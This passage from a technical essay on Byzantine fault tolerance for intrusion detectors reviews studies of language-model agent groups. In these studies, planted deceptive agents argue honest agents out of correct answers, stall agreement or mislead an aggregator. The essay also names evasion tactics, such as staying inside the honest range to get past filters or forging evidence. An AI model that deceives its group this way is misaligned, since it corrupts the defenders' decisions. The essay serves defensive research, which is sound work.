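Among the five detectors, two majorities of three may share only one member, and that member may be the liar. This happened in the example at the start of the section, where the fifth detector completed a majority for each side. Without a central unit, the group therefore needs a quorum of four. But when the honest detectors are split two to two on whether an event is an attack, neither answer can get four votes. The group can solve this by using the quorum to confirm the list of reports and then applying the three-vote majority to that list. An honest detector that voted "no alarm" can sign the list without changing its vote.

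### Agreement on a wrong answer

A protocol could guarantee agreement by always answering "no alarm". Designers therefore add a requirement called *validity*, which ties the agreed value to what honest members proposed. In one common version, if all honest members propose the same value, the group must adopt it. A stricter version allows only values that at least one honest member proposed, though neither version requires the value to be true.

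In the earlier example, the four honest detectors split two to two. The fifth can then decide the outcome without breaking any rule of the protocol, by sending everyone the same false vote. All four honest members record three votes for the wrong answer and act on it together. Because two honest members proposed that answer, the outcome satisfies even the stricter version of validity.

Byzantine agreement therefore lets the group decide without a central unit to count the votes, but it does not help the group catch more intrusions. When one of the five detectors always votes against the truth, the group catches 94.8% of intrusions, the same share as with a central unit. If all four honest detectors lack the pattern for a new attack, the protocol only ensures that they agree, so the group ignores the attack.

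The protocol prevents a split response, which may be worse than agreeing on either answer. If only some members isolate a machine, they can interrupt somebody's work and still leave the malware connected. But if each detector only sends its own alert to an administrator, conflicting alerts do little harm, and the protocol's extra messages are probably not worthwhile.

### Waiting for a member that may have crashed

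The argument so far depends on messages arriving within a known time, so that a member can recognise silence. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the group will reach a decision when even one member may crash. A faulty member can prevent a decision just by stopping, without lying, because the others cannot tell a stopped member from a slow one.

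The first step of the proof shows how the outcome can depend on one member. The five detectors' possible starting votes can be arranged in a sequence from five votes of "no alarm" to five of "alarm", with one vote changing at each step. Validity fixes the outcome at both ends, so the outcome must change between two neighbouring positions that differ in a single detector's vote. If that detector crashes before sending anything, the other four cannot tell which of the two positions they are in and must decide the same way in both. In at least one of them, the outcome therefore depends on whether that detector's messages arrive. The rest of the proof shows that somebody who controls the delays can always hold back the message that would settle the outcome, so the group never decides.

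Despite the theorem, real groups do not usually get stuck, because chance delays are very unlikely to fall in exactly the wrong order for long. Designers have also found several ways to work within this limit. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a protocol that Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published in 1999, never permits two conflicting decisions, however slow the network is. It guarantees *liveness*, meaning that the group does reach a decision, only while messages arrive reasonably promptly. If a leader seems to have stalled, the members' timers run out and another leader takes over. Other protocols have members toss coins when they are stuck, so that the chance of remaining undecided shrinks towards zero.

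An attacker may be able to slow the network, and even a protocol that copes with the delays can lose accuracy. Five detectors that allow for one bad member must decide after four reports, because the fifth may never come. If the missing report belongs to a slow honest detector and the liar has voted "no alarm", all three remaining honest detectors must flag an intrusion to produce three alarms. The detection rate then falls from 94.8% to 72.9%.

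A group can also set a deadline and let each member follow its own judgement after it passes. That may be the only option in a vehicle whose radio the enemy is jamming. This restores speed, but it allows the split responses that the protocol was supposed to prevent.

### Filtering scores among neighbours

In a large network, each detector may hear from only a few neighbours, and it may report a score instead of a vote. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies a method for this situation called W-MSR, short for "weighted mean-subsequence-reduced". Members exchange scores in rounds, and the designer chooses *F*, the largest number of bad neighbours that any honest member should be able to withstand. *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* lists the steps. A member compares its neighbours' scores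 with its own. It discards the *F* highest scores above its own, or all the scores above its own if there are fewer than *F*, and does the same with the lowest scores below its own. It then averages the remaining scores, including its own.

Suppose a detector has a score of 0.60 and receives 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 1.00 from its neighbours, with *F* set to 1. It discards 0.55 and 1.00 and averages 0.60, 0.62 and 0.70, which gives 0.64. If the neighbour that sent 1.00 is lying, no other number it could send would move the filtered average above 0.64 or below 0.59. Without the filter, the average would be 0.694, and the liar could move it anywhere from 0.494 to 0.694.

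Whether repeated filtering brings the whole group to one value depends on who is connected to whom. LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a property called robustness to analyse this. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-empty groups that share no members, at least one group contains a member with at least *r* neighbours outside that group. Five detectors that all receive one another's messages form a 3-robust network.

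In one form of the guarantee, W-MSR works if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no honest member has more than *F* bad neighbours. Every honest member must also apply the filter in every round and give each score it keeps at least a fixed minimum weight in the average. The honest members' scores then converge to a common value between their lowest and highest starting scores. LeBlanc and colleagues allow the bad members to know the whole network and the other members' intentions.

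The number 2*F* + 1 can be explained with two groups, the honest members with the highest scores and those with the lowest. Robustness ensures that a member of one group has at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside it. At most *F* of these neighbours are bad, so if the member is in the high group, at least *F* + 1 are honest members with lower scores. The filter discards at most *F* low scores, so at least one report from outside the group, no lower than some honest score, remains and pulls the member's score down. This reasoning still works if a bad neighbour sends different numbers to different members.

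Having many connections does not guarantee agreement. Suppose two sites have five detectors each, and every detector receives reports from all the others at its own site and from one at the other site. A protocol that relays messages between any two members could tolerate two liars in this network. But if the detectors at the first site all start at 0.2, those at the second all start at 0.9, and *F* is set to 1, each detector discards its only report from the other site. The two sites then never agree, even though none of the detectors is lying.

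*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) describes a version of the original proof that a computer can check line by line. Writing this version exposed imprecise wording in the main theorem and several missing steps in the original proof. These flaws matter to anyone who wants to rely on the guarantee in a security system, because an attacker would look for a case the theorem overlooked.

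Even with a sound guarantee, a group that has to act faces two problems. First, the scores approach each other but may not become equal, so one member may end up just above an alarm threshold and another just below it. The group may then need a final vote to decide what to do. Second, the liar keeps some influence over where the scores meet. In the example, if all five detectors hear one another, the liar can bring the four honest ones to 0.59 by always reporting 0, or to 0.64 by always reporting 1. With a threshold of 0.6, the case is close enough for the liar to decide whether the group raises the alarm, as in the two-to-two vote, even though the guarantee holds.

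Like the median, the filter can exclude a lone detector that recognises a new attack. That detector also averages its neighbours' reports into its own score, which falls towards theirs.

### Detectors that judge one another

*An Agent-Based Intrusion Detection System for Local Area Networks* (Sen, 2010) applies Byzantine agreement to intrusion detection. Agents on many computers share probabilities of attack. A special agent on each computer, the distributed trust manager, exchanges signed messages with its counterparts to work out which computers an attacker has taken over. The group uses the agreement protocol only to identify these computers, and does not vote on whether an event is an attack.

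Each computer takes a turn as leader and sends the others a signed message about its own state. A computer that receives a new message adds its signature and forwards it to every computer that has not yet signed. The honest computers end up with the same set of messages and can compare them. They suspect a leader that stays silent, sends messages only to some of them, contradicts itself or contradicts the majority. The method requires reliable delivery, signatures that nobody can forge and a way to detect missing messages. The comparison with the majority also requires most of the computers to be healthy, which Sen assumes.

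Sen built a prototype on a network of 50 workstations and simulated attacks on some of the computers in a randomly chosen group. In all 50 trials, the others identified the compromised computers and cut them off. This took 15 seconds on average and at most 35 seconds, under heavy traffic.

These trials are encouraging about speed but provide less evidence about a careful attacker. Sen acknowledges that the protocol cannot detect a compromised leader that sends everyone the same message and agrees with the majority. He considers this harmless because such a leader is doing no damage at that moment, and he concludes that the system identifies compromised computers in all possible cases. But an attacker can keep a captured detector working normally until the intrusion the attacker wants to hide. Sen does not describe captured computers that lied selectively or accused healthy ones, and he gives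 no count of healthy computers that the group cut off by mistake.

### Language-model agents with a filter

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether these methods carry over to language-model agents. They asked 15 honest agents, all running on the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. They then added hostile agents, some instructed to push the number up and others to push it down. In each round, an agent saw only the proposals from the previous round. A run counted as a success if all honest agents held the same number at the end.

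With 15 honest agents, the 3*f* + 1 bound allows up to seven hostile ones. The unaided agents failed with well under seven, and sometimes with none. Anand and Pappas then put an ordinary program between the agents. Before each honest agent saw the proposals, the program removed the highest and lowest ones, taking as many from each end as there were hostile agents. The table shows the share of successful runs without and with this filter. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

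| Temperature | No hostile agents | Two hostile agents | Four hostile agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% / 100% | 50% / 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% / 100% | 30% / 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs. A method with a true success rate of 74% would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding ten times in a row. But the difference between the filtered and unfiltered runs is too large and consistent to be mostly luck, at least at the two higher temperatures. Giving the unaided agents up to 30 rounds did not reliably help them.

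A defender rarely knows how many members are bad, so Anand and Pappas also set the filter to remove six proposals from each end when there were zero, two or four hostile agents. Every run succeeded. Without the filter, the success rate was 60% even with no hostile agents, so part of the filter's benefit comes from making up for honest agents that converge poorly.

The hostile agents were easy to filter out because they proposed numbers near 0 or 50, which are the ones the filter removes. Nobody had told them that the honest agents used a filter. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer agent could get past the filter by staying within the honest range. The extreme proposals also explain why the filter kept working when there were more hostile agents than the bound allows. Above the bound, some attack can succeed, but these agents did not try it.

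In a second arrangement, where some agents did not hear all the others, agreement was already frequent without the filter, and adding the filter helped little. None of these tests had a correct answer, so they measured only agreement, and a group of defenders that always agreed on "no alarm" would have had a perfect score.

### What a bad leader costs

Leaders pose a separate problem for language-model agents, because each failed round may take minutes of computing. Jo and Chanik Park compare two leader-based designs. In one, leadership rotates after every failed round. In the other, the group replaces a leader who fails to win a majority within three rounds of debate. A single bad member can waste one round in the first design and three in the second. The delay may be tolerable when the group answers questions, but less so when it has to stop an intrusion.

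Jo's leaderless system, DecentLLMs, has no such rounds to repeat. Its "evaluators" score each answer from the "workers" between 0 and 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The evaluators share their scores through a protocol that prevents a liar from sending different scores to different members. Each evaluator then takes the *geometric median* of each answer's scores, the point with the smallest total distance to them. If there were only one criterion, this would be the ordinary median. Honest evaluators select the same answer because they apply the same calculation to the same scores.

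In Jo's test, the system took about 221 seconds per request, regardless of how many agents were hostile. The delays for the leader-based designs come from simulations that assumed the worst order of leaders, so they overstate the usual delay for a group with one bad member. A delay of 221 seconds is still far too slow for the self-driving cars in the AICA project, which may have to respond to an attack within seconds.

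DecentLLMs also answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, against 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a majority. Jo did not run real votes for this comparison, but assumed that the leader's answer was only just good enough to pass. With nine workers, that means the fourth-best answer for a two-thirds quorum and the fifth-best for a majority. The comparison therefore measures how much a group can lose by accepting a barely adequate proposal, but not how often it would do so.

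Jo also tested resistance to hostile evaluators, using one question and eight honest evaluators. The system still chose a correct answer with six hostile evaluators and failed with seven. The hostile worker's answer contained advertisements and altered numbers, which made it easy to mark down. With one hostile evaluator, that answer scored 28.5 out of 100, while the winning answer scored 88.2. Another wrong answer, from an honest worker, scored 83.0. A hostile evaluator would probably do better to support a plausible mistake like that one than an obviously bad answer.

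### Replies that are never quite the same

One objection is that all these protocols were designed for machines whose replies other machines can compare and check. A language model may word the same conclusion differently each time, or reach a different conclusion when asked again. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues that classical Byzantine protocols do not apply to such agents because they assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour. Jo's paper, which Chu credits with proving that agents with random outputs need new ways of verifying one another, contains no such proof. It mentions unpredictable outputs only as a problem for future work, in a discussion of supplying data to blockchains. Chu also lists the paper twice, under different sets of authors.

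The Byzantine generals problem places no condition on how a general arrives at an opinion. A detector could toss a coin, and the others could still agree on what it had reported, as long as it sent them all the same report. A language-model agent that generated a fresh answer for each recipient could accidentally send conflicting reports and look like a Byzantine member. An ordinary program can prevent this by storing the agent's first answer, signing it and sending the same copy to all the others.

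Determinism matters much more in another common use of Byzantine protocols, where several computers run the same calculation and compare the results. Honest computers should produce identical outputs, so any difference counts as a fault. Language-model agents working on the same alert will often produce different outputs even when none is faulty, so a quorum that required identical text might never form.

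For an alarm, the group can avoid the problem by restricting the verdict to "attack" or "no attack", or to a score. Similarly, Jo's evaluators may hold different opinions, but the protocol carries numbers, which a fixed calculation combines. Anand and Pappas also used an ordinary program to do the filtering, after instructions alone had failed to make the agents converge. Both designs suggest that the model should make the judgement and conventional software should run the protocol. An agent that has to run the protocol itself and makes a mistake counts towards *f*, even if the mistake was unintentional.

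The difficulty returns when the group has to choose a plan in free text. Suppose four honest agents each propose a different plan for responding to an intrusion. A fifth, compromised agent can copy the worst of the four, giving it two votes against one for each of the others. If the group adopts the plan with the most votes, it adopts the worst one, and the result is still valid because an honest agent proposed it. Checking whether two differently worded plans mean the same thing would take another judgement, which a compromised member could also distort. Anand and Pappas leave agreement on plans and structured decisions to future work.

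Chu also objects that classical protocols assume a fixed, known number of bad members, whereas a compromise may spread from agent to agent. The protocols need only an upper limit, *f*, and the filter that removed six proposals from each end still worked when there were fewer bad members than the limit. But if one cause corrupts more than *f* members, the guarantee no longer holds.

A group can most easily stay within these limits if each agent commits to a verdict before reading the others'. In many language-model groups, the agents instead discuss the case first, and in some experiments a single member has talked others out of correct answers before the vote.

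## How one member changes the others' minds

The third premise is that the honest members keep their own judgement after hearing the others' reports. A majority rule limits the effect of a compromised member's own vote, but not its influence on the other members' votes if the group talks before voting.

Suppose the five detectors of the running example exchange scores before voting. The four honest ones each start by putting the probability of an attack at 0.9, and the compromised one always reports 0. In each round, every honest detector replaces its score with the average of all five. The honest scores fall to 0.72 after one round, 0.58 after two and 0.46 after three. If a detector votes for an alarm only when its score is above 0.5, the group would have raised the alarm by four votes to one before the exchange, but after three rounds all five vote against it. Removing the compromised detector's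 vote at that point would not change the result, because the other four scores are already below 0.5.

The W-MSR filter would protect this group because it discards the most extreme scores, including the 0. But language-model agents also exchange arguments, which the filter can't screen because they have no numerical values to rank.

### What discussion does to an honest group

Discussion changes votes even when nobody lies. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents that treat one another's answers as evidence and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Under a symmetry condition, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. Individual agents may become more or less confident, but discussion doesn't make them more accurate on average, and nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from the majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided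 Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes the condition as each agent's belief matching the average belief of its neighbours. It also cites a theorem by Hu and colleagues showing that, under different assumptions, discussion can be more accurate than the first majority vote. A lying agent breaks the symmetry because it influences the others' beliefs without updating its own.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured the effect with three copies of the same model, none of them hostile. The copies answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own for three rounds. For comparison, the same copies reconsidered each question for three rounds without seeing the others' answers. With two of the three models tested, debate made the majority about 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the first independent vote. The third model's gain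 of 0.5 points could have been due to chance. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after reconsidering alone.

Three voters who tend to be right or wrong together count for less than three independent ones. Batra and colleagues treat three agents as equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, where ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. This gives three voters when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. On questions that had divided the agents at the start, three agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after separate reflection. A group that talks for long enough therefore loses most of the protection expected from the voting calculations, even with no attacker involved.

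The same experiments show how early an agent changes its mind. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read the others' messages and made them answer before they had written any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 48.5% to 65.4% already gave the new one, depending on the model. When agents had reflected alone, the range was 12.6% to 35.4%. Much of the reasoning in a transcript may justify a switch that has already happened, so an analyst can't rely on it to explain why an honest member changed its answer.

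In one of the models, the other agents' reasoning accounted for 69% of their influence, and their answers alone accounted for the rest. If members could share verdicts but not arguments, a lying member would probably have less influence, but still some.

### Groups that never finish

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of language-model agents a task with no right answer. Each honest agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if it stopped with all honest agents holding the same number and at least one of them had started with it. The second condition is the stricter kind of validity described earlier.

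The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two fairly small open models from Alibaba. Of the 600 games without a bad member, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games, and groups of sixteen in 33.3%.

Merely warning the agents that bad members might be present made groups less likely to agree. With the larger model, 59.1% of the warned groups agreed, compared with 75.4% of the groups whose instructions didn't mention bad members. The unwarned groups also finished in about half the time. Telling every agent to be suspicious may therefore make a group slower and less likely to agree even when it has no bad members.

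Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on the larger model. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the rate of valid agreement. Most of the failures were games that ran out of time, and the groups seldom settled on an invalid number. The Byzantine agents had this effect even though the rules made them send every member the same message.

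The stopping rule explains some of the stalling. With eight honest and four Byzantine agents, stopping the game takes eight of the twelve votes, so one hesitant honest agent can keep it going if the Byzantine agents never vote to stop. With only one Byzantine agent, six of the nine votes are enough, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

The wording of the instructions may also have contributed. The warned agents read in one place that *all* agents had to propose the same value to win, and in another that only the honest ones did. An agent that took the first statement literally would have waited for a Byzantine member to agree. Berdoz and colleagues note that they tried only one Byzantine strategy and one family of models. Agents with a stronger model or clearer instructions might well do better.

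### Honest agents argued out of right answers

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates a member's influence from its vote most clearly. Three honest agents discussed multiple-choice exam questions with one *insider*, a compromised agent that took part as an ordinary member and argued for a wrong option. The insider had no vote, and the group's answer after three rounds was the majority answer of the three honest agents.

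The honest agents answered 68.9% of the questions correctly without the insider and 25.4% with it. The accuracy of the majority answer fell almost identically, from 69.1% to 25.6%. These figures come from 1,200 debates on 400 questions, so chance can't account for the difference. In at least 68.5% of the debates, the honest majority chose the option the insider had argued for. The insider had no vote and could not control the count, so the group failed even though the first premise held.

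The result depends heavily on the insider's skill. Ju and colleagues had trained it for this purpose. When they used the same underlying model without the training, the honest agents' accuracy fell only to 61.0%. The best persuader from earlier research lowered it to 42.8%. The trained insider did about as much damage on four sets of questions that were not in its training. In a number game, it also worked against most of the other models the researchers tested, but it had no effect on agents running on Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google.

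*MADBench* (2026), a set of security tests for debating agents, reports more reassuring results. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer during debate. Groups running on stronger models also resisted attacks better. One plausible reason for the contrast is that the persuaders differed in skill, given how little the untrained insider achieved, but the tests differ in other ways too. Together, the two sets of results suggest that honest agents can resist an unskilled liar but may still be unable to resist a skilled one, so security teams need to plan for skilled liars.

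The insider's influence also depends on which agents it can reach. Ju and colleagues varied the connections between agents in the number game, where the honest agents had to gather at one number and the insider tried to stop them. The insider did the most harm when it was connected to all the honest agents, and less when it was connected to two. It had no effect at the end of a chain, where it could reach only one agent, or at the tip of a star-shaped network whose central agent was instructed to be stubborn. A more suggestible central agent might have passed the influence on.

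Most of this evidence comes from quizzes and number games. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) uses somewhat larger models, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, but it also has its one hostile debater discuss maths and science questions. Honest agents answering an exam question have little evidence beyond the arguments, whereas a defender can search the logs, which ought to make it harder to mislead.

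That advantage is smaller if the defender searches badly. Tsegai and colleagues found that four of the five simpler procedures they tested on security alerts dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches returned no records. No hostile member had steered those searches. One could try to, but the quiz results don't measure how often it would succeed.

### Filtering messages and training the listeners

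Ju and colleagues tested four defences in the exam debates. Three filter or weigh what each agent receives: a version of W-MSR; CP-WBFT, which gates messages by confidence; and Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent screens the others' messages by content. The fourth, *adversarial training*, changes the honest agents themselves. The table shows accuracy under each defence.

| Defence | Without the insider | With the insider |
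|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Even the best filter recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. In the number game, where the insider cut the agreement rate from 45.8% to 14.0%, W-MSR raised it to 23.3% and the other two filters did not help. Self-Anchored Consensus also reduced honest agents' success rate in reaching agreement to 25.1% when there was no insider.

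W-MSR did far better against an insider that chose numbers at random. Groups using the filter against this insider agreed in 66.1% of games, more often than undefended groups with no insider. Anand and Pappas saw a similar side benefit in their tests. The filter did much worse against the trained insider than it had in those tests, and they had warned that it might do worse against a cleverer opponent.

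For adversarial training, Ju and colleagues ran the insider against the honest agents and collected the situations in which it pressured them. They had the honest agents' model write several replies to each situation, then trained it to prefer replies that gave the same answer as the agent had given in the same debate without the insider. The trained agents were also better at resisting the persuader from earlier research, scoring 68.1% compared with 42.8% for untrained agents.

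This is the most encouraging result in the section, but the training rewards an agent for sticking to its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Accuracy did not fall when there was no insider, so the agents don't seem to have become too stubborn for ordinary debate. A harder test would be to give the right answer to only one honest member and see whether it could still convince the rest, as a detector would have to if it alone had the pattern for a new attack.

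Ju and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain the insider against any of the defences, as a determined attacker would. They also leave four cases to future work: groups with several insiders, groups in which a judge decides, groups that mix different models, and agents with tools. The last case matters most for security, because a defender with tools can check a claim instead of judging how convincing it sounds.

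### Teams in which one agent has the last word

A deceptive member can also persuade a central agent that writes the group's final answer. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) studied a *mixture of agents* in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*. Three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a seventh, the aggregator, reads the second set and writes the final answer. On a test of general questions, another model preferred the team's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model 49.2% of the time. One deceptive agent in the second group of three reduced this to 37.9%, slightly below the 38.1% that the aggregator's model scores on its own.

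Performance fell more on a reading test. The agents in the first two rows each had a different part of a long text, and the aggregator had none of it. Wolf and colleagues gave the honest agents the right answer and told them to argue for it without stating it. The team answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. With one deceptive agent just before the aggregator, it answered 44.3% correctly, not much better than the 37.9% the aggregator scored by guessing without the text.

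The aggregator received reports from only three of the seven agents, and one of those three was deceptive. The other two reports still supported the right answer. When Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive agent's report, accuracy rose by 45 points, even though this also removed that agent's part of the text. The group would have lost much less accuracy if the compromised agent had sent no report.

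One liar did less damage when every agent in the first two rows had the whole text. With a different model as aggregator, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 87.8%. Larger aggregators were harder to fool on the reading test but not on the general questions.

The most effective defence on the split text sorted the three reports into two groups by similarity of meaning and discarded the smaller group, which restored accuracy to 82%. This is in effect a majority vote on what the reports mean, so it would also discard a correct report if it was the only one.

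Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied both weak and malicious members in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and tested them on programming, arithmetic, translation and text-comparison tasks. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% when the agents passed work down a chain, 10.5% when they discussed it as equals, and 5.5% when a higher-ranking agent received several versions of the work. The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the last arrangement, one figure for each way of introducing errors, so the ranking of the three arrangements is more dependable than the exact numbers.

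Even the ranking may partly depend on the faulty agent's job. In the chains, Huang and colleagues corrupted the agent that wrote the program, while in one of the hierarchical systems they corrupted one of two debaters overseen by a judge. Whatever the team's structure, a faulty agent will cause more damage when it does the work alone than when another agent produces a competing version. In two systems, they also tested a faulty agent that assigned tasks, and it did more harm than a faulty agent that carried them out.

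A false comment can be enough to change another agent's judgement. In one example, an agent reported a bug in a piece of code. The faulty agent returned the same code with a comment claiming to have fixed the bug, and the first agent approved it. A false note that somebody had already cleaned an infected machine might mislead an automated defender in much the same way.

Huang and colleagues combined two defenses: they told every agent to challenge what it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In a three-agent chain whose programming score had fallen from 76.2% to 43.3%, this brought the score back to 75.0%. But the inspector is also a member of the group, and because it can rewrite the messages everyone else receives, an attacker who took it over would be better placed than one who took over any ordinary member.

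### Why some groups stall and others give wrong answers

Berdoz's groups mostly failed to agree, whereas Ju's exam groups agreed on wrong answers. The rules of the two tasks explain much of the difference. In Berdoz's number game, no number was correct, so the Byzantine agents could not lead the honest agents to a wrong one. The Byzantine agents won if time ran out, and because success required every honest agent to hold exactly the same number, they only had to confuse one of them. In the exam debates, a majority decided after three rounds, so the insider gained nothing by delaying and instead tried to win support for a particular wrong option.

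Ju and colleagues ran both kinds of task with honest agents on the same model, Qwen3.5-9B. One insider prevented agreement in most of their number games, which allowed ten rounds, and produced wrong answers in the exam debates. The same model failed in different ways under different rules, but the insider's goal also changed.

An attacker has an incentive to stall a group of defenders that waits until everyone agrees, and to persuade members of a group that must vote at a deadline. Either tactic may be enough for an attacker whose malware is already running on a machine, if the machine stays connected until the group decides. An attacker who wants the group to isolate a healthy machine has to persuade enough members to win the vote.

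### Recording verdicts before anyone speaks

The simplest way to protect the third premise is to have each member record a verdict before it reads anything from the others, and to count only those verdicts. The verdicts have to stay hidden until every member has recorded one, or the last member to report could read the rest first. The insider's arguments then come too late to change the result, and the five detectors again decide by an ordinary majority vote.

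Removing debate sacrifices little accuracy if all members have the same evidence. Batra and colleagues found that debate added only about one percentage point to the accuracy of the first vote, which fits the theorem in *Debate or Vote*. Giving up that point seems worthwhile, because debate can also let an insider lower accuracy by more than forty points.

Acting on the verdicts that members give after discussion brings back the insider's influence, even if their first verdicts were recorded. The record could still serve as a warning, for example by sending a case to a human analyst when discussion has overturned the first majority. Some of those warnings would be false. Batra and colleagues found that among honest groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 17% to 27% had settled on a different answer from the first majority's.

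Evidence from real alert sorting supports the same conclusion, though no member was hostile. Tsegai and colleagues found that when an agent reviewed its own verdicts, it corrected 16 wrong ones and spoiled 79 right ones. In another procedure, the agent asked itself checking questions, which corrected 25 verdicts and spoiled 132. In AIDA, the separate Judge corrected 31 of the Strategist's wrong verdicts and spoiled none. Further thought therefore does not reliably improve a decision, and it seems to help more when a fresh reader examines a verdict already on record.

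### When each member holds part of the evidence

Independent voting works badly when no member has enough evidence to reach the right verdict alone. Suppose one event in twenty is an intrusion, and that a certain kind of intrusion leaves two traces in different parts of the network. Each trace is six times as likely during an intrusion as during a harmless event, and the two are otherwise unrelated. A detector that sees one trace raises the odds of an intrusion from 1:19 to 6:19, a probability of 24%. With both traces, the odds would be 36:19, or 65%. If detectors vote "alarm" only above 50%, none of them does so alone, and the group raises no alarm even if a single vote is enough to trigger one. If they share the traces before voting, they all vote "alarm".

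Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks of this kind for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. All the agents in a group share some facts that favour a wrong option. Each also receives facts of its own, and only the combined facts reveal the right option. Across 15 models, the agents were right between 8% and 22% of the time before discussion and 30.1% of the time on average after it. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues had selected most of the tasks because agents with partial information failed them, so the figures describe the worst case for independent verdicts.

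Free discussion did not solve the problem either, because the agents tended to discuss facts they all knew and then agreed too soon. A more orderly exchange worked much better. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the best evidence and voted. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 80.0%, with similar gains for two Gemini models.

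Sharing can also help agents that don't use language. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) trained software agents to defend a simulated network, with each agent seeing only its own section. The agents learned to send one another single-bit messages. In the largest network tested, they lost an average of 26.4 points to attacks and wasted actions. Agents trained by another method, which drew on information about the whole network, lost 43.4. The two training methods differ in more than the messages, so the messages may not explain the whole difference in losses.

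Another advantage of a one-bit message is that it can carry a warning but not an argument. A false warning might make another agent waste time analysing a healthy machine, but it would be less likely to make that agent disregard its own sensors. Contractor and colleagues did not test this, since none of their defenders was compromised.

Members are least able to check one another's evidence in the situations where they need it most, as with the split text in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues. A compromised detector that holds one of the two traces can withhold it, and no voting rule will recover it. The detector can also invent a trace when another detector has seen a harmless one, which raises the apparent probability of an attack from 24% to 65% and causes a healthy machine to be isolated.

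The orderly exchange that Li and colleagues recommend is untested against this problem, because no member of their groups was trying to bring about a wrong decision. They did instruct some agents to dissent. With GPT-4.1, one dissenter in a group of four raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, apparently by stopping the group from agreeing too early, but with Gemini-2.5-Flash, one dissenter lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%.

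A reasonable compromise is for members to exchange records before voting and to leave conclusions and arguments until afterwards. AIDA partly does this by keeping retrieved evidence in a ledger that agents can add to but not rewrite. A compromised machine can still supply a forged log entry, but the other members can compare it with any available records from machines the attacker doesn't control. They also vote before seeing any persuasive message that could change how they interpret the entry.

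## Weighting members by their record

An equal vote gives a detector that nobody has updated for a year as much influence as the best detector in the group. Giving better members more weight can correct this, and the fourth premise requires any unequal weights to match how reliable the members are now. But a group can only measure how reliable they were in the past, and an attacker who takes over a member with a good record also gains its weight.

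### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose each member is right with a known probability *p*, whether the event is an intrusion or harmless, and the members err independently. Suppose also that intrusions and harmless events are equally common and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm. In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that under these conditions no rule beats a weighted vote in which each member's weight is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds that it is right. A member that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, one that is right 60% of the time has 0.41, and one that is right half the time has 0. A member that is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so its vote counts toward the opposite answer.

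When some members report an attack and the rest report a harmless event, one side is right and the other is wrong. The group should pick the side more likely to be right, which it can find by multiplying the members' odds of being right on each side and comparing the two products. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the group can use the logarithm of each member's odds as its weight and add up the weights on each side. *Online Mixture of Experts* has a proof along these lines. If intrusions are rare or a miss is worse than a false alarm, the group changes the margin it needs for an alarm, but the weights stay the same.

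Weights help most when members differ widely in quality. If one member is right 95% of the time and four are right 60% of the time, the good member has a weight of 2.94 and the other four have a combined weight of 1.62. The group therefore always follows the good member and is right 95% of the time, compared with 80% under an equal vote. But one member then controls every decision, so the first premise fails.

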